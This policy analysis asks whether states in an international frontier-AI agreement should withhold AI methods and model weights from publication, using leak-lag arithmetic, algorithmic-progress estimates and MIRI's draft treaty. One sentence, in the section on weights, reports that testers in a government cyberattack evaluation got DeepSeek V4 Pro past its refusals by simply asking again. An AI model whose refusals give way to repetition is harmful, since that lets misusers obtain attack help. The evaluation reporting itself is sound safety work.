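# Joint Limits on Publishing Frontier AI Methods and Weights Under an International Agreement

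## What the parties would withhold, and from whom

Publication restraint is an agreed duty not to release specified artificial intelligence (AI) methods or models. States could accept this duty as part of an international agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The duty is meant to address a free-rider problem, in which a state that keeps to the limits but still publishes its research gives that research to any government or company secretly breaking them. No such agreement is in force, and people who want one disagree about whether its members should withhold their research or publish it.

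Parties are states that have joined such an agreement, and all other states are non-parties. Frontier methods are techniques, not yet widely known, for training or running the most capable AI systems.

### What an agreement would limit

Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, a computation over a huge body of data that produces a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Proposals tend to start with a ceiling on that number because the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find and monitor than ideas.

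The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose staff expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published one detailed draft in November 2025. It describes a deal between the United States and China that other states would join later. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the parties would monitor any training run above 10²² FLOP and ban any above 10²⁴. By 2025 developers had already trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times the proposed limit. The parties would also move every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and 16 of these chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

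Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving under a fixed cap on computation as data and algorithms got better. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation, which steadily lowers the number of chips a forbidden capability requires. MIRI's draft therefore restricts some research as well as computation. It allows "controlled" research to continue under monitoring and bans "prohibited" research entirely.

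### How a secret breach gets a free ride

A covert program is AI development that someone hides from the other parties in breach of the agreement, or that a non-party hides while the parties try to hold it back. It could be a ministry's project or the work of a company whose own government is unaware of it. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the NATO members, with some states outside it that have much less, but not negligible, ability to build frontier AI. Finke also assumes, pessimistically, that no signatory can switch off another's development. A great power would then keep its word mainly to protect its reputation, which an undetected breach would not damage. The agreement's strength therefore depends heavily on how small and well hidden a covert program can be while still making progress.

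Published methods let it be smaller. Suppose an operator has 16 H100s, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a year the cluster gets through about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would need five years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in MIRI's draft. Now a laboratory in a compliant country publishes a method that gives the same result for a fifth of the computation, and the operator needs one year. Nobody has smuggled a chip, and no inspector has missed anything. (A serious covert program would presumably hide more than 16 chips, but the proportion holds at any size.)

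Published weights help the program more, because they spare it the original training run. It can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are free for anyone to take, and train it further. It can also train a second model on the first one's outputs to copy some of its abilities, a technique called distillation. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that users can often remove its safeguards easily. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. This limit makes most sense as a guard against someone who starts from existing weights.

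Restraint in publishing could lengthen the leak lag, which is the time between a party's discovery of a method and the method's arrival in a covert program. If the party publishes the method, the lag can be as short as the time it takes to read and apply a paper. Otherwise, the covert program has to steal the method, hire somebody who knows it or discover it independently.

### Secrecy, a research halt and a ban on releasing weights

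Talk of "closing" AI research runs together three different rules.

Under a secrecy rule, research continues but the results stay inside the laboratory. The parties' own systems can keep improving, within whatever limits the agreement sets on training. As unpublished methods accumulate, there is also more for a spy or a departing employee to take.

A research halt prevents new discoveries that could be published or stolen, but the parties also give up any good use they might have made of those discoveries. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an eventual worldwide halt on frontier development until the field has justified confidence that it can resume safely. Even in their plan for a halt, they list the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate research problems. This seems clearly right, because a halt does nothing about methods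 that laboratories found earlier and never published.

A weights rule forbids the release of trained models but doesn't restrict papers, so a laboratory could obey it while publishing its whole training recipe. Today, it is more common for laboratories to release weights and withhold parts of the recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A recipe is most useful to a cheating program that has plenty of hidden chips but lacks know-how, while weights are most useful to one with too few chips to train a strong model itself.

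Publication restraint covers the secrecy rule and the weights rule. A research halt is a separate measure that an agreement can include or leave out.

### The public, non-parties and fellow parties

Anything published on the open web is available to everyone, so a party that wants to keep a method from one hostile government must also keep it from its own universities and start-ups. Much of the burden of restraint falls on them.

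The public also includes criminals and terrorists, and much of the case against open weights is about them. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious groups, for example by helping them make biological weapons. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, also discusses the spread to non-state groups. This worry supports a looser rule than the free-rider problem does. Governments afraid only of terrorists could keep sharing methods with one another confidentially, which would not be safe if they feared that one of them might run a covert program.

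Non-parties include rivals, allies that have not signed and states with no frontier AI. The parties could refuse them weights and still let them use the models. One way is a hosted service, where customers send requests over the internet and the model stays on the developer's machines. Another is structured access, which lets approved people study or use a model without receiving its weights. China's commerce ministry made a similar distinction in draft export controls in October 2026. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts foreigners' access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Hosting a model still allows some of its capabilities to spread, because users can train other models on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

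Deciding what to withhold from fellow parties is difficult because one of them may be cheating, yet parties cannot check on one another without disclosing some information. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a training run above the monitoring threshold would report its code, data and estimated FLOP to a joint technical body, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run. The body would keep the details of its own tests of new models secret by default. Inspectors from a rival state could therefore know more about a laboratory's training run than computer scientists at a nearby university. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the joint body protects the information it receives, and a party that distrusts the body will want to disclose as little as possible.

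### Who publishes what in late 2026

The leading American laboratories already withhold most of this. They sell access to their strongest models without releasing the weights, and they disclose little about training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects. Some of that drop may be due to changes in the index, since the team rewrote its indicators and added new companies between editions. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, published its model's FLOP total in 2024 and withheld the figure in 2025.

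Chinese laboratories release the weights of capable models. Hedlin lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the strongest open-weight models, and puts open models only months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on a widely used capability index were closed and the next four were open. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

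Chinese laboratories publish methods as well. DeepSeek's technical reports on its V3 and R1 models described the architecture and the reinforcement learning in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild parts of them. DeepSeek and Alibaba still sit in the same middling group of the transparency index as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, probably because 29 of the index's 34 indicators on how a company builds a model concern data or computing resources. A developer can explain a new algorithm fully, say nothing about its data and score badly. The algorithm may well be more useful to a covert program than the data.

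Joint restraint would therefore affect the parties very differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already withhold the weights of their best models, and a secrecy rule would make much of their current practice a legal requirement. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, would have to end the open publishing that won them users abroad. Hedlin warns that if Washington proposed safety rules for open weights while having no comparable open models of its own, the proposal could look like a pretext for crippling China's AI industry. Limits on publication would be just as open to that suspicion.

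Chinese policy is not fixed, however. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both open source and sharing and for security and controllability in a July speech, and concludes that Beijing has yet to decide how to balance them. The October draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that size, according to Chan (2026) in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. But the draft would not restrict technology already public through open releases or academic papers, and it promises simplified licences for open-source exports.

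DeepSeek has begun to set its own limits. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy of 3 December that requires a separate approval to release a model's weights, even after the company has cleared the model for its hosted service. DeepSeek will compare each model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. It can release a model that trails the strongest open one under standard procedures. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will release it only after documenting a margin of safety. Because these standards are relative, if other developers stopped releasing weights, DeepSeek's next model would more easily count as the strongest open one and face a stricter review.

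The White House, by contrast, planned in August to exempt open models from its voluntary government review of advanced AI, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Much of American industry also opposes restricting open weights prematurely. Twenty-five companies and institutions, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter to that effect, according to *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Anthropic, Google and xAI did not sign.

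### Diplomacy and the competing proposals

The agreements the two governments have made so far are thin and do not limit training runs or publication. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they set up a regular dialogue in September 2026 on "super intelligence", the White House's new term for AI in general. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to exchanging views on risks and benefits and to a channel for reporting incidents. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in late November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side has explained how that would work.

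MIRI's draft would require the parties to ban some research and any sharing of it, and to keep other research under review. In Barnett and Scher's agenda, tight security for weights and algorithms is part of preparing for a worldwide halt.

Hedlin, by contrast, wants the United States to fund safer open-weight models of its own instead of leaving open-weight models to China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for a deal between the United States and China, goes further and calls for total research transparency, which would open AI research covered by the deal to scrutiny.

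## How much delay withholding can cause

Whether the parties should withhold their research depends partly on how long doing so would delay a covert program's success. No one can test that directly, but one can estimate the delay with simple arithmetic from rough measurements of how fast AI methods improve and how long the leading laboratories' rivals take to catch up.

### The routes to a method

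A covert program can learn a published method by reading about it. If the method is unpublished, the program can still steal it, hire someone who knows it, rediscover it, or infer it by studying a product that uses it.

The program will presumably take the fastest route open to it, so closing that route delays it only by the extra time the next fastest takes. For example, the program might get a method working one month after reading a paper about it, 10 months after setting out to steal it, 14 months after starting to infer it from a product, or 36 months after starting its own research (these numbers are invented). If the parties stop publishing, the program loses nine months. It would lose 35 only if theft and inference also failed. Good security at the laboratories would then add another four months by forcing the program to infer the method instead of stealing it. But security would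 add no delay if the paper were still public, because the program could read the method there.

Withholding can also make a secret AI program easier to detect. Stealing a method by hacking or bribing an employee can expose the program, whereas thousands of people download a published paper without attracting attention. Withholding that adds only a few months of delay could therefore still help the parties' intelligence agencies. The arithmetic below leaves this benefit out.

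Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, considers similar routes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) for companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. It doubts that these companies can fully keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs, partly because the leaders can copy good ideas too. A covert program loses nothing when the leaders use the same ideas, because it only needs to reach a fixed capability.

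### A worked example

Suppose that the largest training run a covert program can manage is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also the ceiling in MIRI's draft. About 80 H100s could do this in a year. (*AI 2040: Plan A* tries to estimate how many chips a program could hide.) Suppose also that the program's target is a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, 100 times more than it can manage. That is roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025. Epoch AI gives speculative estimates of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

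If methods improve by a factor g each year, then after t years one operation does the work of gᵗ operations today. The program can reach its target when gᵗ equals 100, which gives a wait of

t = ln(100) / ln(g) years.

The example assumes that published methods improve by 3x a year and that the program, cut off from everyone else's research, improves them by 1.5x a year on its own. Measurements support the first rate, but the second is little more than a guess that a small, isolated group does worse than the whole field.

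The program waits 4.2 years if the parties publish everything at once, and 11.4 years if it receives nothing and has to rely on its own research. The parties can therefore gain at most 7.2 years by withholding their methods.

If every advance leaks one year after its discovery, the program always has the methods that the parties had a year earlier. Ignoring its own work, it waits 5.2 years. The parties gain exactly one year, the same as the leak lag, and a six-month lag would gain them six months. They would get the full 7.2 years only if they kept every new method secret for at least that long.

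The program's own work has a limited effect on this. If it only rediscovers things that will leak anyway, the wait stays close to 5.2 years. If its discoveries are all different from the parties' and the gains multiply, its methods improve by 4.5x a year when the parties publish, and it waits 3.1 years. A one-year lag raises that wait to 3.8 years, which gains the parties about nine months.

The same arithmetic lets us compare withholding with chip controls. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a one-year lag sets the program back as much as losing two-thirds of its chips. Doubling its chips would make up a little under eight months of that lag.

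The parties gain more time if some methods never leak than if all of them leak late. Suppose that all advances are equally large, and that the program gets every second one promptly and never gets the rest. Its methods then improve by a factor of the square root of 3, or about 1.7, each year, and it waits 8.4 years. That is 4.2 years longer than if nothing were withheld, whereas keeping every method secret for a year would gain the parties only one year. This suggests that closely guarding a short list of methods could gain the parties more time than a broad rule under which methods still leak.

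The formula covers only the final training run, but a program also needs computing power for experiments. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with relatively few chips, spend much more computation on experiments than on their final runs, even though they can read everything the field publishes. Actual waits are therefore probably longer than the formula gives, with or without restraint.

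### How fast methods improve

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance fell by about 2.8x a year, or 22,000x over the whole period.

Some later estimates are close to this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x a year from the falling prices of using open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5x by comparing training computation with the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the field's history from experiments on individual methods and could account for only 2.1x.

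Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 estimate, now trusts it less. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho finds published estimates ranging from 1.1x to 300x a year and says a doubtful statistical assumption may have made the 2024 figure much too high. Ho's best guess has still risen to about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x, partly because it now includes post-training, which the earlier estimates mostly missed.

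Ho also suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, including data generated by other models, and less from better algorithms. If so, a new secrecy rule would protect less than the 3x figure suggests, because the leading laboratories already say very little about their data and much of that progress never appeared in papers.

All these figures may still be too low for a covert program. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes progress at the frontier from catching up, which means reaching a capability that someone else has already reached, but with less computation. The program in the example is catching up. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the post fits a line at each level of capability through the models that set a new record for the least training computation. The median slope was 16x a year and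 a weighted average was close to 60x. The post's overall estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is 20x, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

Commenters had some reason to object to the method. The slopes at different capability levels ranged from about 2x to almost 30,000x. Developers may also have tuned the later models to do well on the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training computation partly because they use more computation each time someone runs them. But the main critic agreed that 3x was too low an estimate for catching up, and expected the computation needed for one high level of capability to fall about 13-fold in the following year.

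| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | Wait if the parties publish | Wait if advances leak a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 3.5x | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 10x | Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 20x | *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

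The lag adds one year in every row, which is a quarter of the original wait at 3x and half of it at 10x. If the high estimates are right, withholding is relatively more valuable, but the agreement faces a bigger problem overall, because a program 100 times short of its target reaches it in two or three years whether or not the parties publish.

The highest rates are partly due to developers catching up by training on the outputs of stronger models. A covert program that had no stronger model to learn from would probably catch up more slowly, so restricting weights and access could lower g as well as delay the arrival of new methods.

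### If the parties stop the research as well

During a research halt, the program progresses only at its own rate. In the example, a halt that the parties obeyed would gain the full 7.2 years without requiring them to keep any new secrets.

During a halt, laboratories would still have to keep their existing unpublished methods secret. Suppose that when the halt begins, they hold methods worth a 3x improvement, or about a year's progress. If research were continuing in the open, a program that stole these methods would save about a year. During a halt, the same theft would save it 2.7 years of its own slower work, cutting its wait from 11.4 years to about 8.6. Securing old methods therefore matters more under a halt than under a rule of secrecy.

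A halt might also slow the program's own research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that if the agreement made frontier research a crime, total effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. Scher, who works at MIRI, calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort would reduce progress from 3x a year to 1.12x, and the program would need 42 years. It would surely take less time than that, because researchers tend to pursue the most promising ideas first, so cutting effort by nine-tenths would slow progress by less than nine-tenths. And if a well-funded state ran the covert program, most of the world's remaining effort might be inside it.

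### Rediscovering a method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence on how hard it would be for a program to rediscover withheld methods by itself. It catalogues 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all of them in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and noted how powerful the hardware was.

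About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half needed less total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, which is around 10²¹ FLOP. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in under two hours and perform 10²¹ FLOP in two days. Scher knows of no way to find every eight-chip cluster in the world.

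Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But Barnett counted only the experiments reported in papers about successful ideas, leaving out the failures and false starts that came before. Repeating an experiment is much easier than finding the right one to run, and researchers who can read a published paper avoid that search. The count also excludes later work that tested the ideas at larger scale and unpublished discoveries at closed laboratories. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would probably use them more carefully than the researchers whose experiments Barnett counted.

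New ideas also take increasing amounts of computation and hardware to develop. The computation used for innovations in Barnett's catalogue grew by about 2.5x a year, and the hardware by 2.1x. If these trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and, excluding innovations that need hardly any computation, 10²⁴ FLOP. The program in the example would have to use its largest possible run to develop one idea. So withholding new methods may cause a longer delay than withholding the older ones would have.

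Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to think small programs would struggle. They started with a small Transformer, swapped its modern components for older ones and measured how much more computation it needed. They also compared it with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer. Together, the modern components and the Transformer design itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding rough estimates from other papers for better data and a few other improvements brought the total to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

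They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If the trend continues up to 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training computation for notable models in 2023, switching to Transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. Changing how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more data reduces it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of all the progress that the team could reconstruct.

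The correction to how developers divide training computation between model size and data is a good example of a method worth withholding. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra computation on a bigger model. Two years later, DeepMind researchers showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it came from experiments that were too small. A covert program with few chips could easily make the same mistake, but if the correction were published, the program could learn it from one sentence. The Transformer is a weaker example, because it took little computation to develop and already outperformed the alternatives in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that other methods may look worse at small scale but better at large scale. A program with few chips would probably discard them.

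It is unclear how far to trust these results. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 depend on extrapolating by a factor of 10,000 or more. The team ran no experiments on training data and left out the recent work on reasoning. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in their data and judged it negligible, though Anson Ho now thinks it plays an important role.

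Even if the results are right, they imply only limited protection against the program in the example, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is large enough to benefit from everything that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The program would be unable to use only those methods that help at still larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as there is enough training computation to exploit them. A program stuck at 10²⁴ FLOP would then eventually stop improving, however much published research it used. Withholding methods would add no further delay, because the shortage of chips would already be stopping the program.

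The results cast more doubt on the rate of 3x. Ho and colleagues measured it over years in which developers' computation budgets grew by about 4x a year, and much of the gain may have come from using the same few ideas at ever larger scales. An agreement would end that growth. An improvement of 76x at small scale between 2012 and 2023 is only about 1.5x a year. If methods improved that slowly under an agreement, the program would wait about 11 years even if the parties published everything, and there would be much less progress for restraint to delay.

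### How quickly followers have caught up

Past replications give some idea of how long withholding might realistically delay others. OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Two years later, Meta shared a model of the same size, OPT-175B, with researchers. The paper was public throughout, so the delay was mostly due to cost, engineering and a lack of urgency.

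Later followers caught up faster, even when less had been published. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

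In both cases the followers had seen a working product, so they knew the problem could be solved. Keeping methods secret can't hide this from a covert program while the product is on sale.

There are many more measurements of the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones, most between three and eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla gets 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo.

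Estimates of the delay depend heavily on the test, as the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about two months behind the American frontier, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the gap at about eight months. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and kept some private, so a developer could not have prepared for them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model on cyberattacks. V4 Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not itself been at the frontier.

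AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber skills in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that open models might not keep pace with the big jump that two closed models had made in April. Later tests suggest that they haven't fully kept pace. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. It completed an average of 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, level with the closed models of six or seven months before.

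These gaps only approximate the leak lag. They are measured between release dates, and a laboratory may have had its method working for months before it released anything, so the time from discovery to copying is longer. The followers were also companies that could hire openly, buy access to the leaders' products and read one another's papers, all of which would be harder for a covert program. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they expect the next developer to take a couple of years to catch up.

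A leak lag of one or two years therefore seems plausible for parties that stop publishing while still selling access to their models, but a lag of seven years does not.

### What weights add

Weights need separate treatment, because in the worked example the wait ends as soon as somebody releases the weights of a model with the target capability. If open models stay three to eight months behind the frontier, that happens less than a year after the frontier reaches the capability, so the 4.2-year wait for better methods hardly matters.

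A downloaded model is also cheap to use. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost it about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI estimates the cost with DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.19. V4 Pro refused a few of the shorter tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

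The program can also train the model further. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, almost six times the largest run that the program in the example can manage. If the program downloads Kimi K2.5, it gets the benefit of that computation and can use its whole budget for improving it. But Epoch AI points out that strong general reasoning usually takes a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, and the program would have to do that itself.

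Weights have recently become valuable in another way, because models now do some AI research. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. A covert program has to recruit some of them, and any of them could talk or defect, or inspectors monitoring their jobs could notice that they have left. Models are much easier to hide than researchers. The program can run as many copies as its chips allow, and smaller models run on consumer hardware.

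Releasing a model's weights could undo much of what the parties gain by withholding their methods. Suppose that a downloaded model speeds up the program's own research from 1.5x a year to 2x. With no leaks, its wait falls from 11.4 years to 6.6. That one release shortens the wait by almost five years, while keeping methods secret could add at most 7.2. If the parties mean to restrict methods, they should probably first restrict the weights of models that are good at AI research. Scher's list of measures for enforcing a ban on research includes stopping the spread of such models.

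The size of the speed-up is uncertain. The models would run on the same chips that the program needs for experiments. If experiments limit the pace of research, extra researchers, human or AI, will help only a little. Scher notes that there is no public answer to how much frontier research depends on computing power, and Anson Ho calls the evidence shaky. A covert program is short of chips almost by definition, so it would probably gain less from AI researchers than a large laboratory would.

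Released weights cannot be recalled, so a restriction applies only to later models, and a covert program could start from any model already on the internet. Under MIRI's draft, that starting point would be high. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are above the draft's ceiling, so anyone can already download models that the agreement would forbid everyone to train. When it took effect, a ban on releasing weights would mainly hold back closed models that were already ahead of the open ones by roughly three to eight months. The ban would never protect much more than that lead if the parties then halted their own progress, but it would protect more each year if they kept improving their models in private.

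## Treaty clauses, review before publication and domestic law

To delay a covert program by even a year, the parties would have to agree on which methods to withhold, appoint someone to judge individual papers, and make those judgments binding in their own countries. MIRI's draft provides treaty language for the first task but leaves much of the other two to each country's law.

### The research articles in MIRI's draft

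Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. ASI is artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The article lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or "dramatically" cut the computation it needs
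- methods for training outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays free as long as it does not advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division inside the joint technical body classifies restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments must let the division review controlled research. They may not assist or share prohibited research, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or supplying controlled tools and chips.

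Publishing is one of several listed ways to help with banned work. The two research articles contain no separate secrecy rule, because under a ban there should be no new results to keep secret. If the parties preferred to continue frontier research but keep its results secret, Article VIII would not be enough. Its ban on publishing applies only to prohibited research, so a laboratory could do controlled research under monitoring and then publish it. A secrecy rule would need its own clause, perhaps one that forbids anyone to disclose a listed method without clearance, even if the research behind it was lawful. A ban on releasing weights would also need separate wording, since Article VIII covers research, not trained models.

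Article VIII also leaves unclear how the ban would apply to existing knowledge. Universities already teach the Transformer, and a ban on "teaching" prohibited research could end a graduate course on language models if the division defined its categories broadly. The drafters presumably had new work in mind.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricted any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It also defined frontier methods more concretely, as model designs, training algorithms, ways of choosing or generating data, and ways of spreading training over many chips. It excluded techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompting. The November draft restricts less research, but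 reviewers would have to decide what is "significant" or "dramatic".

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they want the ban because better algorithms would weaken the limits on chips. If algorithms improved 3x a year, after two and a half years a single H100 could do what now takes the 16 that the draft leaves unmonitored. Governments might eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. A sudden jump would be more dangerous because it might come with little warning. Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer alone with a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed, equal to about two years of progress. An approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start.

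This is a better argument for banning research than for keeping it secret. Under a secrecy rule, the parties' own laboratories would keep improving their methods, and each improvement that got out would weaken the chip limits.

Article IX requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the restrictions. The agency must keep in touch with researchers working close to the restricted areas, penalise violations, and run a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. Parties must also change their laws where necessary. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. An agency could plausibly get to know the 5,000, but reviewing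 everything the 70,000 write would be much more work.

### One paper under review

Neither article explains how anyone would review a paper. Scher's 2026 paper, which lists 28 ways to verify a research ban, includes two relevant steps. High-risk organisations and researchers would register their plans in advance and submit their results before publication. An invented example shows what else the parties would have to settle.

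Suppose three university researchers find that changing the order of a model's training data gives the same performance with 40% less computation. They ran all their experiments on eight H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored.

Three university researchers whose work was subject to review would have to submit it early. Computer scientists often share code during a project and post a preprint before any journal has seen it, so a review that began at the journal would come too late. Scher accepts that this semi-public way of working would have to change for high-risk research. But it isn't obvious that the three researchers' work would count as high-risk, and if it didn't, they could publish immediately. A duty that covered only the big laboratories would miss many useful methods, because many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue came from experiments as small as theirs.

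An automated classifier could screen the submission and pass doubtful cases to human reviewers, who would have to decide whether a 40% saving in computation is "dramatic". If methods improve by 3x a year, that saving equals five or six months of the field's progress, and many reviewers would probably approve the paper. But if the gains multiply, five such papers would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 13, so the division would need a rule for judging papers' combined effect. Reviewers also couldn't tell from small experiments whether the saving would grow or vanish at a larger scale. Finding out would require a larger experiment, which might itself be restricted research.

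If the division clears the paper, the team publishes it. If the division classes the work as controlled, the team can continue under monitoring. If the work is prohibited, the team has to stop, and the national agency would presumably take charge of the drafts, code and experiment logs. The three researchers would still remember the idea, which is short enough to state in one sentence.

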